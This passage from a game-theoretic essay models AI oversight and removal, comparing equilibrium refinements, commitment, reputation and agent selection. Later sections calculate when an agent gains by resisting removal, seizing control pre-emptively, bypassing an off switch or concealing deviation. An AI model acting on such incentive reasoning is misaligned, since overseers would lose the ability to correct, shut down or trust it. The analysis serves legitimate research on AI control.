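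Chassang first asks which populations would recover from an invasion by a few newcomers. A population of agents that simply share their beer wouldn't, because selfish agents would outgrow them. Adding a rule to trade only with agents that share isn't enough either. When everybody shares, an agent that drops the rule loses nothing, and once enough agents have dropped it, selfish agents can spread.

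The rule that works requires agents to trade only with partners that follow the whole rule, including this requirement. Chassang calls such agents norm enforcers. If they send half their beer to humans, they can repel invaders that make up less than a third of the population. But a population of selfish agents is also stable, so the stability test leaves more than one outcome, as subgame perfection does in the base game.

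Stochastic stability goes further. Mutations keep occurring in a finite population, and one asks where the population spends its time as they become very rare. This favours states that are hard to leave and easy to reach. In a population of N agents that are either selfish or norm enforcers sharing a fraction s of their beer, the long-run share of norm enforcers is

(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)).

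With ten agents and s = 0.5, this is about 0.2%. Selfish agents gain ground on norm enforcers when they make up more than a third of the population and lose ground when they make up less. Chance mutations therefore tip the population towards selfishness much more easily than back.

Chassang's solution is a "pragmatic" enforcer that shares its beer and shuns other types only while its own type has a large enough majority. Otherwise it behaves selfishly, so it does not fall behind the other types. In the model with two types, the population spends at least half its time with everyone a pragmatic enforcer, if the required majority is large enough (at least two thirds when enforcers share half their beer).

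He also ran simulations in which an OpenAI language model, gpt-6-luna, made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each row below gives the average of ten runs.

| Initial constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Total beer sent to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share half | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also trade only with agents that share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also require partners to be equally selective | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
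| Relax these rules when others share little | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

The ranking of the shares agrees with the theory, but generosity declined under all four constitutions. Requiring partners to be equally selective also prevented so many trades that humans got hardly more beer than under the simpler trading rule. The simulations only loosely test stochastic stability, because the theory concerns very rare mutations, while each farm here had a 25% chance per round of having one principle rewritten. The agents also revised their constitutions after every round to improve productivity, so some of the drift may have come from these revisions rather than from selection.

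Selection of this kind differs from a threat because Chassang's agents follow inherited principles and do not change their behaviour to avoid later punishment. Humans in the model also cannot remove them. To apply stochastic stability to the base game, one would have to specify how plans spread among agents and among overseers, and how often each group's plans change at random. If new agents copied the longest-serving agents, a strict overseer would favour compliance even among agents that never considered removal, because compliant agents would last longer. Under a lax overseer, compliance would have no such advantage. The outcome would therefore also depend on how removal rules spread among overseers, which Chassang's model does not cover.

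Plans may already spread in this way without agents copying themselves. Chassang cites reports that OpenAI's agents used a shared message board during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent posted its mistaken idea of how an evaluation was scored, and later agents adopted it. The attack lasted only a few days, so it provides little evidence about which ideas would persist.

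Results from other simulations depend heavily on how agents are selected. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) starts with equal numbers of cooperative, deceptive and purely payoff-maximising agents, and lets each type grow when it earns more than average. In one of the games, the payoff-maximisers take over. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who tend to copy the AI assistants of more successful users, with occasional random changes. That population keeps fluctuating around a typical mixture of types rather than settling on a single one.

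*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a bias towards cooperation persists in populations of only 12 agents. Earlier work on hundreds of agents found that newer models made outcomes worse for the group, and it is still unclear whether population size or the way strategies spread explains the difference. An overseer can use these results to predict how its own agents will behave only if it knows that they change in a similar way.

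The following table lists what each approach selects in the base game and what it relies on.

| Refinement | Outcome selected | Assumption relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Subgame perfection | None: strict, alternating and lax equilibria remain | Players act in their own interest after every history |
| Trembling-hand perfection | None: the same three remain | Mistakes are rare and independent |
| Play based only on the incumbent's record | None: strict and lax remain | Each replacement is a fresh start |
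| Markov perfection | Universal deviation | Reports that don't affect payoffs don't affect behaviour |
| Small private payoff variations | Universal deviation if memory is limited | Overseers forget old reports, and replacement is costly |
| Renegotiation-proofness | Universal deviation if c is positive | Only the overseer and incumbent negotiate, and later overseers honour the deal |
| Pareto selection | None: the overseer and the agent disagree | Players avoid an equilibrium if another is better for all |
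| Backward induction | Universal deviation if c is positive | Everyone knows the last period |
| Risk dominance | Depends on how one simplifies the game | Two players with two choices each |
| Global games | None without further assumptions | Players have private signals about a shared uncertainty |
| Stochastic stability | None without further assumptions | Plans spread by success and sometimes change at random |

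## Which assumptions about the overseer and the replacements leave one outcome?

Most refinements that select a single outcome in the base game select the one in which every agent deviates. The alternative is to change the game, either by giving the overseer new powers or by assuming that agents differ.

### An overseer that binds itself

Suppose the overseer installs a switch that removes the agent after every bad report, and nobody can override the switch. The agent then doesn't have to guess what the overseer will do, because the overseer has no decision left to make. With the example values, complying is worth a total of 3.16 to the agent, compared with 2.42 for deviating once and 1.82 for always deviating. Complying is the agent's only best reply, so the lax and alternating equilibria disappear.

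For compliance to be the only outcome, the agent must strictly prefer it. An overseer that can commit to a rule would like to remove as few agents as possible, and the mildest rule that can sustain compliance removes the agent with probability 2/9 after each bad report. At exactly that probability, the agent is indifferent between complying and deviating, so deviating is also a best reply. To be sure of compliance, the overseer has to set the probability slightly higher, and it should leave a wider margin if it is unsure of the agent's payoffs.

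Partial commitment can rule out the lax equilibrium. Suppose the switch responds to only 30% of bad reports, and the overseer chooses whether to remove the agent after the rest. Even if the overseer never removes an agent itself, complying is worth 4.72 to the agent and always deviating is worth 4.26, so universal deviation is no longer an equilibrium.

The agent also has to know about the switch, because a secret switch would remove agents without changing how they behave. Liu and colleagues fix the AI agent's policy in advance instead of the overseer's, and they likewise assume that the overseer observes that policy before choosing its own.

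Events in 2026 give little reason to treat an AI developer's published policy as binding. In February, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge concerned development, not the removal of a deployed agent, but Anthropic could rewrite it, just as an overseer may be able to rewrite a removal rule. A developer with a close competitor also loses more by pausing, and in the base game, an overseer whose replacement cost exceeds 1 won't replace even an agent that is certain to deviate.

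In September, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). A developer can evidently act on a bad report even when doing so is partly against its own interest. But OpenAI withheld a model from release, which is different from removing one in service, and nothing in the article suggests that it had no choice. An overseer in the strict equilibrium also acts on bad reports by choice, so the decision isn't evidence of commitment.

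### An overseer with a reputation to protect

An overseer that can't commit to a policy in advance might still convince agents that it is strict by removing some of them. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed how much a long-lived player can gain from building a reputation when each of its opponents plays only once. The result requires opponents to think it possible, however unlikely, that the player is a type that always acts in a certain way.

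The following example applies their argument to removal. In each period, a new agent chooses once whether to comply or deviate. It gains 0.4 by deviating and loses 1 if it is removed. The overseer always sees what the agent did. The overseer gets 1 if the agent complied and 0 if the agent deviated, and loses 0.1 if it removes the agent. Agents initially think there is a 1% chance that the overseer is strict, meaning that it removes every agent that deviates.

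An agent deviates only if it puts the chance of removal at 40% or less. If the overseer then removes it, later agents have seen something that they thought had at most a 40% chance of happening but that a strict overseer would certainly do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the overseer is strict rises at least 2.5 times. It can't rise above 100%, so an overseer that always removes deviating agents will face at most five of them. In general, the number of deviations k satisfies

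k ≤ ln μ / ln p,

where μ is the initial probability that the overseer is strict and p is the highest chance of removal at which an agent still deviates. If μ were 0.1% instead of 1%, the limit would rise only from five to seven.

The overseer can always imitate the strict type, so in every equilibrium its average payoff is at least

(1 − dᵏ)g₋ + dᵏg*,

where d is its own discount factor, g₋ is its payoff when it has to remove an agent (−0.1 here), and g* is its payoff when agents comply (1 here).

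| Overseer's discount factor | Lowest average payoff in any equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | −0.07 |

A very patient overseer therefore gets almost as much as it would if it could commit in advance. An impatient one gets no useful guarantee, since it could get 0 anyway by never removing anyone. The overseer in the base game ignores the future, so it would never accept a loss now to build a reputation.

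The argument is weaker if the agents are also long-lived. Suppose an agent in the base game, with perfect reports, thinks the overseer is either strict and removes every agent that deviates, or lax and removes none. If the agent could deviate only once, it would comply as long as the chance of a strict overseer was above about 7%. But a long-lived agent that deviates and isn't removed learns that the overseer is lax, and can then deviate forever. This makes it more attractive to test the overseer by deviating, so the agent complies only if the chance of a strict overseer is above 44%.

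Long-lived agents may also violate a more basic assumption behind the limit on k, that an agent deviates only when it doubts it will be removed. A long-lived agent may deviate even when it expects to be removed for it, if it thinks complying would bring worse treatment later. The number of deviations then no longer measures how much the agents still have to learn about the overseer.

Under further conditions, some payoff guarantees also hold against long-lived opponents. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) lists several papers that derive such bounds, beginning with one by Klaus Schmidt in 1993. But Kartik and colleagues cite work by Cripps and Thomas and by Chan on the difficulty of obtaining tight predictions when both players are long-lived. An overseer's reputation is therefore more useful and reliable against many agents that each serve briefly than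 against a single agent that stays for years.

### Choosing good agents or disciplining bad ones

So far every agent has been strategic, complying only when it benefits from doing so. If some agents are well-behaved and comply whether or not they benefit, the overseer has another reason to replace an agent, because the next one might be better.

Fearon (1999) argued in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* that voters use elections both to choose good politicians and to punish bad performance, and that these aims conflict. By election day the incumbent's performance is over, so if voters see any difference between the candidates, they should vote for the one who will do better next term, even if a different voting rule would have disciplined the incumbent more effectively.

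A two-period version of the base game shows the conflict. Half of all agents are well-behaved, and strategic agents always deviate in the last period because replacement can no longer hurt them. A new agent would comply in that period with probability 0.5, so it is worth 0.4 to the overseer after the replacement cost. The overseer replaces the first agent only if the chance that it is well-behaved has fallen below 40%.

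Suppose κ is 0.3, so that strategic agents would comply in the first period if a bad report meant certain removal. If they all complied, the overseer would learn nothing about an agent from a bad report and would have no reason to pay for a replacement, so the threat would be empty. In the only equilibrium, strategic agents comply 87.5% of the time, which leaves the overseer indifferent between keeping and removing an agent after a bad report, and the overseer removes the agent with probability 5/6. If κ is 0.4, the threat is too weak, and all strategic agents deviate.

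| | κ = 0.3 | κ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all agents that comply in the first period | 94% | 50% |
| Overseer's expected payoff in the second period | 0.50 | 0.57 |

At κ = 0.3, the overseer gets good behavior in the first period but learns so little that its second period is no better than if it had kept the first agent without observing its behavior. At κ = 0.4, the strategic agents reveal that they are strategic, so the overseer makes a better choice of agent for the second period.

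Well-behaved agents also change the number of equilibria. When there were none and the last period was known, the only equilibrium was for every agent to deviate. Once they are included, each of the two versions of this example has a single equilibrium, in which the overseer sometimes removes agents.

### Replacement and reputation over the long run

Kartik and colleagues study a setting with no last period. Each new agent is well-behaved with probability π₀, independently of the others, and only the agent knows its own type. The overseer still cares only about the current period. The replacement cost must be smaller than both π₀ and 1 − π₀, and it must be impossible for a report to prove that an agent deviated.

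An agent's reputation is the probability, given its record, that it is well-behaved. Suppose an agent has reputation π, and a strategic agent with the same record would comply with probability s. Keeping the agent then gives the overseer an expected payoff of

π + (1 − π)s.

In equilibrium, the overseer compares this with the same quantity for a new agent, minus the replacement cost. A strategic agent chooses whatever gives it the highest total. The overseer updates reputations by Bayes' rule, except that it may believe anything just after keeping an agent it was certain to replace. As before, play depends only on the current agent's record. Such an equilibrium always exists.

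The theorem depends on whether any removal rule could make a strategic agent comply in every period. In the base game, which has only two possible reports, such a rule exists exactly when the incentive condition holds, and it holds if κ is at most 0.65.

| Incentive condition | Agents comply in every period | Agents comply in every period from some date on |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | In some equilibria | In some equilibria but not all |
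| Fails | In no equilibrium | In all equilibria |

Every equilibrium eventually has compliance if and only if no equilibrium has it in every period. The overseer is therefore certain to end up with a well-behaved agent if it can't fully discipline strategic agents, but not if it can.

The second row is easy to check with the discount factor of 0.5 from an earlier example. A strategic agent's future is then worth at most 2 in total, so a good report is worth at most 0.5 × 2 = 1 to it. Complying makes a good report 40 percentage points more likely, which is worth at most 0.4. That is only just enough to offset what the agent loses by complying, and only if the agent could deviate forever without being removed, so strategic agents always deviate.

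If half of all agents are well-behaved, the overseer replaces an agent whose reputation falls below 40%. One bad report at the start lowers an agent's reputation from 50% to 17%, so the overseer replaces it. Three good reports at the start raise it to 85%, and a bad report then lowers it only to 54%, so the agent stays. A strategic agent lasts about 2.5 periods on average, while a well-behaved one has about a 69% chance of never being replaced. The overseer takes about five periods on average to find an agent that it will never replace.

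The wait can also be long, averaging about 25 periods in this example if only 15% of agents are well-behaved. Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that new strategic agents almost always deviate when the incentive condition fails, well-behaved agents are scarce, and replacing an agent reduces the overseer's payoff only slightly. A replacement then looks hardly better than the current agent, and the overseer removes an agent only when nearly certain that the agent is strategic.

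### Why the overseer finds a well-behaved agent

The proof for the case where the incentive condition fails has two parts. The first shows that no strategic agent stays forever. As reports accumulate, the agent's reputation settles in one of two ways. The overseer may become certain that the agent is strategic, and will then replace it if it deviates, because a new agent might be well-behaved. Otherwise, the agent must be complying so regularly that its reports no longer distinguish it from a well-behaved one. But a strategic agent complies only under a real threat of removal, and because the reports are noisy, the overseer will eventually remove it even if it complies.

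The second part shows that each well-behaved agent has some chance of staying forever. Since new agents sometimes deviate, the overseer keeps any agent whose reputation is high enough. The argument therefore depends on whether reputations can get that high.

Suppose reputations had a ceiling below 100%. A good report must not raise the reputation of an agent just under the ceiling any further, so a strategic agent there would have to comply with probability near 100%. When the incentive condition fails, however, the agent will keep complying only if its prospects after the best report improve by at least a fixed amount each time. Its prospects can't improve without limit, so at some point it deviates. The next good report is then evidence that the agent is well-behaved, and it raises the agent's reputation above the supposed ceiling.

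Each new agent therefore has the same positive chance of being well-behaved and staying forever. With an endless supply of independent agents, a well-behaved one eventually arrives and stays forever.

### Replacing an agent with a good reputation

When the incentive condition holds, this argument fails because the overseer may remove well-behaved agents too. Kartik and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which this happens. With the original example values and half of all agents well-behaved, this equilibrium can work as follows.

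- A new strategic agent complies half the time, so the overseer expects compliance from a new agent with probability 75%.
- After its first good report, an agent complies in every period, and the overseer keeps it until its next bad report. The overseer then replaces it. If the overseer kept it by mistake, a strategic agent would deviate from then on.
- An agent that starts with a bad report loses its place with probability 39%. If it is strategic and stays, it complies slightly more often than before, which keeps the overseer indifferent.

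An agent with one good report followed by a bad one has a reputation (the probability that it is well-behaved) of 56%, compared with 50% for a new agent. A strategic agent with this record would deviate, so the overseer expects the agent to comply with probability 56%. A replacement would comply with probability 75%, which is worth 65% after the replacement cost. The overseer therefore replaces the agent even though it is more likely than its successor to be well-behaved.

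In every equilibrium without eventual compliance, the overseer sometimes removes an agent with a better reputation than a newcomer's. If it never did, some well-behaved agent would stay for good.

The damage is small in this example. Once an agent has a good report, it complies for ten periods on average before its next bad one, and agents comply in about 97% of all periods. The overseer does worse during the 25 periods of searching described above. An overseer with limited time may therefore prefer an equilibrium in which compliance never becomes permanent.

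The bad equilibria also require players to randomise. If agents never randomise, every equilibrium leads to eventual compliance. Kartik and colleagues see no compelling reason to exclude randomisation, partly because without it there might be no equilibrium when the incentive condition fails.

The guarantee still holds when some agents always deviate, but it depends on how long agents can serve. If agents also leave for other reasons, no well-behaved agent stays forever. The overseer still has a well-behaved agent most of the time if such departures are rare, but it barely benefits if they are frequent. For example, suppose δ is 0.5 only because newer models replace half of all deployed agents each period. If half of all agents are well-behaved, the overseer gets compliance in about 58% of periods, hardly more than the 50% it would get by picking agents at random.

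No one has proved that the guarantee holds for a patient overseer either. Kartik and colleagues can't rule out that such an overseer would remove agents before their reputations became high enough to protect them.

### When the replacement is a copy

The model assumes that the overseer can learn nothing about a replacement from the agent it removed. This is a reasonable simplification for politicians but often not for AI agents, because a company that shuts down one agent may start another from the same underlying model, with the same tendencies.

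If every replacement is an exact copy, the overseer can't get a better agent by removing the current one. Once the overseer knows that the model is strategic, the game is the same as the base game, and universal deviation is again an equilibrium.

Suppose a replacement is a copy of the present agent with probability r and an independent draw otherwise, and that strategic agents always deviate. Replacing an agent with reputation π then raises the chance of compliance by (1 − r)(π₀ − π). If the agent is certainly strategic, the gain is (1 − r)π₀, and the overseer replaces it only if this exceeds the replacement cost. With π₀ = 0.5 and a replacement cost of 0.1, r must be below 80%. Above that, the overseer keeps an agent that it knows will always deviate.

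One advantage of copies is that the overseer can pool their reports. A company running a hundred agents based on one model could learn in a day what would take months to learn from a single agent. To use that knowledge, it would have to switch to a different model rather than just restart the agent.

The overseer may have few different models to try. Kartik and colleagues note that when the supply of politicians is limited, selection is certain to succeed only if at least one of them is good. Suppose five developers sell suitable models, and each model independently has a 10% chance of being well-behaved. There is a 59% chance that none of them is, in which case replacing one with another would not help. Tests before deployment could let the overseer compare the models sooner, but they wouldn't add a well-behaved model to the supply.

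### A single equilibrium when the agent can improve its reports

Ekmekci and colleagues also obtain a single equilibrium from hidden types, with a different set of assumptions. Their main application is an investor who funds a startup without knowing whether its project is viable. The investor watches a noisy performance measure X, which changes over time according to

dX = μα dt + σ dB,

where B is random noise. For a viable startup, α is always 1. A startup that isn't viable chooses α between 0 and 1, and imitating a viable one more closely costs it more. The investor gets occasional opportunities to end the relationship and wants to do so only if the project isn't viable.

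The investor stops funding the project once its suspicion, the probability that the project isn't viable, reaches a cutoff. An impatient startup never manipulates its reports. A patient one doesn't manipulate them while suspicion is low, but does so more and more as suspicion approaches the cutoff, then less and less beyond it. In one numerical example, manipulation begins at a suspicion of about 20%, peaks at the cutoff of 57% and ends at 63%.

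Performance therefore often looks best shortly before the investor withdraws. If the investor can stop the relationship often enough, extremely precise reports make the startup manipulate so heavily that the investor learns nothing useful. The same happens as the investor and the startup become very patient. So the only equilibrium can be one in which the overseer learns nothing useful from its evidence.

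The uniqueness depends on several restrictions. Players' choices must be a smooth function of the current level of suspicion alone. This is a version of Markov perfection, but past reports matter here, unlike in the base game, because they are evidence of the agent's type. The viable startup has no choices to make. If it could choose its performance at no cost, there would be another equilibrium in which both kinds of startup perform equally badly and the investor ignores the reports.

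Ending the relationship also gives the investor a fixed payoff that depends only on the startup's type, whereas in the removal game the value of a replacement depends on how the next agent behaves, so expectations about replacements can sustain several equilibria. In the main version of the investor model, the startup's conduct doesn't directly affect the investor's payoff, so the result applies better to an overseer choosing an agent for later work than to one that needs good conduct now.

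### When the agent and the overseer want the same thing

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, align the interests of an AI agent and a human. At each step the agent either acts alone or asks for oversight, while the human decides whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

The main condition is that the interaction forms a potential game, which means that whenever one player alone changes its policy, its expected total payoff changes by exactly as much as a single shared function, Φ. A second condition is that, apart from the effect on Φ, the human never benefits from being asked. Under these conditions, if the agent gains by acting alone where it used to ask, Φ rises by the same amount and the human gains at least that much.

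The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the agent and the human identical payoffs, but this can still leave two equilibria. In one experiment, an unsafe action reduces the shared payoff by 50, and asking and overseeing reduce it by 0.1 each. If the agent is about to do something unsafe, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | −50 | −50.1 |
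| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

If the agent acts without asking and the human trusts it without overseeing, neither gains by changing strategy alone, because asking and overseeing only help together. This is therefore an equilibrium, although both players would much prefer the safe one. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe equilibrium with as little oversight as possible exists when the players consider only safe policies. They do not prove that it is the only equilibrium of the full game.

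However, the bad equilibrium is easy to leave, because the agent prefers to ask as soon as the chance that the human oversees exceeds 0.2%. This may help explain why training led to the safe outcome in Overman and Bayati's experiments. They trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the human, on simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On tasks held out from training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. Both models learned from the same reward, so the experiments don't show what an agent with conflicting interests would do.

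A second version lets the human's and the agent's payoffs differ and makes shutdown the human's only way to intervene. If the human shuts the agent down with probability q whenever it asks, asking lowers the agent's expected payoff by q times the value it expects from continuing. So if q is above zero, an agent that expects any benefit from continuing never asks. This is harmless under the model's assumption that the human values the agent's next action and its consequences at least as much as the agent does. In the base game, deviating is worth 1 to the agent and 0 to the overseer, so the assumption fails for deviation, the action the overseer needs the threat to prevent.

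## What if the agent can hide its conduct or prevent its removal?

The agent in the base game cannot prevent its removal, and it can improve its reports only by complying. An agent with more options might resist (act to prevent its removal) or conceal (make bad conduct look good).

### The resistance window

Suppose the overseer tries to remove the agent after every bad report, and the agent can resist. Resistance succeeds with probability s, and the agent then keeps serving as if the report had been good. If resistance fails, the overseer removes it. Resisting lowers the agent's payoff by k whether or not it succeeds, where k is measured on the same per-period scale as V, the value of staying. On that scale, a one-time loss of 1 is a k of 0.1.

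An agent facing removal gets 0 if it accepts and sV − k if it resists, so it accepts only if V is at most k/s. The incentive condition, meanwhile, sets a minimum for V. The agent therefore complies without resisting only if

(1 − δ)κ/(δ(q0 − q1)) ≤ V ≤ k/s.

In the example, V is about 0.32 and the lower bound is 0.04/0.36, or about 0.11, so the agent has enough at stake to comply. Whether it also accepts removal depends on k/s.

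| Chance that resistance succeeds | One-time cost of resisting | k/s | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.50 | Complies and accepts removal |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | Complies but resists removal |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.02 | Deviates and resists removal |

An agent that complies but resists removal is hard to recognise in advance. It earns good reports nine times out of ten, and the overseer discovers the resistance only when trying to remove the agent. When resistance takes little effort and works reliably, a bad report does so little harm that the agent stops complying too.

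A larger stake V gives the agent more reason to comply and also more reason to resist removal, because both protect V. For example, cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% raises V from 0.32 to 0.55. This exceeds 0.50, so even the agent in the first row now resists when it faces removal. Catching more real deviations doesn't have this side effect, because it leaves a compliant agent's V unchanged. Raising q0 from 0.5 to 0.9 halves the lower bound to about 0.06. If k/s is below the lower bound, no stake works, because any stake large enough to make the agent comply is also large enough to make it resist.

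The upper bound assumes that successful resistance only returns the agent to its old position. If resistance ended oversight for good, the agent could deviate forever, which is worth 10 in total instead of 3.16. The agent would then accept removal only if k/s were at least 1, so all three agents in the table would resist.

### Would a rational agent seize control first?

An agent that can end oversight for good need not wait for a bad report. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when it would act early. In each period the agent gets 1, and humans shut it down with probability p. It can instead seize control, which always succeeds. It then forgoes one period's payoff and loses a further C, but nobody can ever shut it down again. It gains by doing so if

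C < δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

The first term is the value of running freely from the next period on, and the second is the value of staying under human control. With δ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, the agent would accept a loss C of up to 48.75 to seize control. With δ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, the limit is 3.74. An agent with δ = 0.5 and a 50% risk would not seize control even if C were zero.

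Saklakov concludes that if the agent loses nothing by seizing control, no peaceful equilibrium is stable, because humans who understand its incentives will shut it down first.

The assumption that the attempt always succeeds matters a great deal. If it succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in shutdown, the first term shrinks to sδ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, the agent has reason to try only if its chance of success exceeds 58%, even if trying has no other downside. For the more patient agent, the threshold is 51%.

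Saklakov also treats the risk of shutdown as fixed, whereas a removal rule makes it depend on the agent's conduct. In the base game, a compliant agent's place is worth 3.16 and running freely from the next period on is worth 9, so the agent would accept a loss of up to 5.84 to seize control. This is more than 3.74 because the agent also escapes having to comply. If the overseer never removed a compliant agent, the limit would fall to 3. Fewer false alarms therefore give the agent less reason to risk its place by trying to seize control before it faces removal, although they give it more reason to resist once it is about to be removed. Even with perfect reports, the agent has some motive to seize control unless it loses no more than 0.1 a period by complying.

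The claim about equilibrium is also slightly too strong. If the agent gains exactly nothing by seizing control, leaving each other alone is still an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, since neither side would gain by attacking. If the agent would lose by attacking a trusting human, peace is possible but not guaranteed. Saklakov compares the situation to a security dilemma with two equilibria, one peaceful and one in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

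### Can a bargain replace the threat?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and AI systems are likely to end up in conflict if all they can do is threaten each other. Saklakov summarises their view of the default outcome as a prisoner's dilemma among several parties.

Suppose two parties each get 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) describes a proposal by Salib and Goldstein to give AI systems rights to make contracts and hold property, so that both sides could gain from repeated trade. If trade adds 2 to each side's payoff from mutual peace, a side with a peaceful partner gets 5 by keeping the peace and only 4 by attacking. Mutual attack is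 still an equilibrium, though, so these rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

In the removal game, paying the agent for each period of service increases V, which strengthens its motive to resist removal as well as its motive to comply. A parting payment, which the agent receives only if it accepts removal, weakens both motives because it makes removal less of a loss. Since a removed agent can't spend anything, the overseer might spend the money on a goal the agent cares about. The agent in the second row of the table complies but resists removal. A parting payment worth between about 0.76 and 3.89 to that agent makes it accept removal and still leaves enough of a loss to keep it compliant. No payment does both for the agent in the third row, because one large enough to make it accept removal would leave too small a loss to deter deviation.

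This remedy requires the overseer to do more than keep or remove the agent. It also depends on a promise to pay the agent once it can no longer act, and the overseer would be tempted to break that promise because it would gain nothing by paying. An enforceable contract would make the promise more believable, which is an argument for the kind of rights Salib and Goldstein propose.

Mohseni objects that trade protects humans only while they have leverage. In the model, humans need a certain share of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that cares nothing for humans will leave them that much only if the share is smaller than the sum of two losses, both measured as shares of the AI's output. The first is what the AI would lose without human cooperation, and the second is the loss humans could inflict on it. Suppose humans need a third of all resources. If the two losses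 are 30% and 10%, a deal can leave humans better off. If the AI's output grows tenfold and humans can still inflict only the same absolute loss, the second figure falls to 1%, the total falls to 31%, and no such deal is possible.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds a similar dependence in a model of natural selection. AI systems built on the same underlying model and infrastructure can all fail at once, and humans decide which to restore. If humans favour the systems that have helped them, helping can give those systems an advantage in the long run, even though it slows their growth in normal times. The advantage disappears if humans can't tell which systems helped, or if the systems become good enough at restoring themselves.

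An AI that is gaining power can't credibly promise to keep a bargain it makes today, so humans may halt its development even when both sides could gain from continuing. Mohseni computes an example over a grid of possible later situations. In it, humans halt development inefficiently in 65% of the situations if the AI gives no weight to human welfare, and in 86% if the weight is 0.8 out of 1. Moderate concern for humans can make inefficient halts more common because it improves the present deal, which gives humans more to lose by continuing. In this example, the inefficient halts disappear only once the weight exceeds about 0.995.

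These objections limit the proposal more than they refute it. Mohseni writes that Salib and Goldstein themselves set aside the most capable AI systems, which might need nothing from humans. An overseer that can still remove its agent can usually bargain with it, but the deal may not last once the agent can prevent its own removal.

### When the agent is unsure what the overseer wants

The agents discussed so far want to keep their place. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) wants only what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

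Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 2 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case applies, letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, such a robot never gains by disabling its off switch, and loses by doing so if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

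Human error weakens this result. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 1.2 − 2e, so the robot waits only if e is at most 40%. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good waits only if e is at most 5%. In this example, the robot defers as long as the human is no more likely to be wrong than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and reach a similar conclusion. They say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

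The robot accepts shutdown because it can learn something about what is good from the human's decision, not because it is threatened with removal. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would never gain by waiting. The strategic agent in the base game doesn't gain from information about what is good, because it already knows that it prefers to deviate. An agent's uncertainty about human preferences can therefore substitute for the threat of removal, but only if someone can build the agent with the right goals.

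It also works only if the human is well enough informed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models cases where the human and the AI see different things. In its example, an assistant has code to delete some files for its user. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives both of them the following payoffs.

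| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, which the user then allows on version 2.0 and stops on version 1.0. So an assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch even when it shares its user's goals and the user is perfectly rational.

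Garber and colleagues show that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the AI less can make the AI defer less often, and so can allowing limited communication. Full communication solves the problem. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, it could leave every decision to the user, for an average payoff of 2.

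Bypassing the switch benefits the user in this example, but an overseer that saw only the bypass couldn't tell this assistant from an agent trying to avoid removal.

### Appearing to comply

An agent that can hide its conduct can do better by deviating, even if it gives up more each period than it would by complying. Suppose an agent in the base game can deviate and guarantee itself a good report by giving up 0.6 a period, while complying means giving up only 0.4. Concealment brings it 0.4 a period for as long as it likes, or 4 in total, compared with 3.16 for complying. Concealment brings more in total because it removes the risk of false alarms, which an honest agent still faces.

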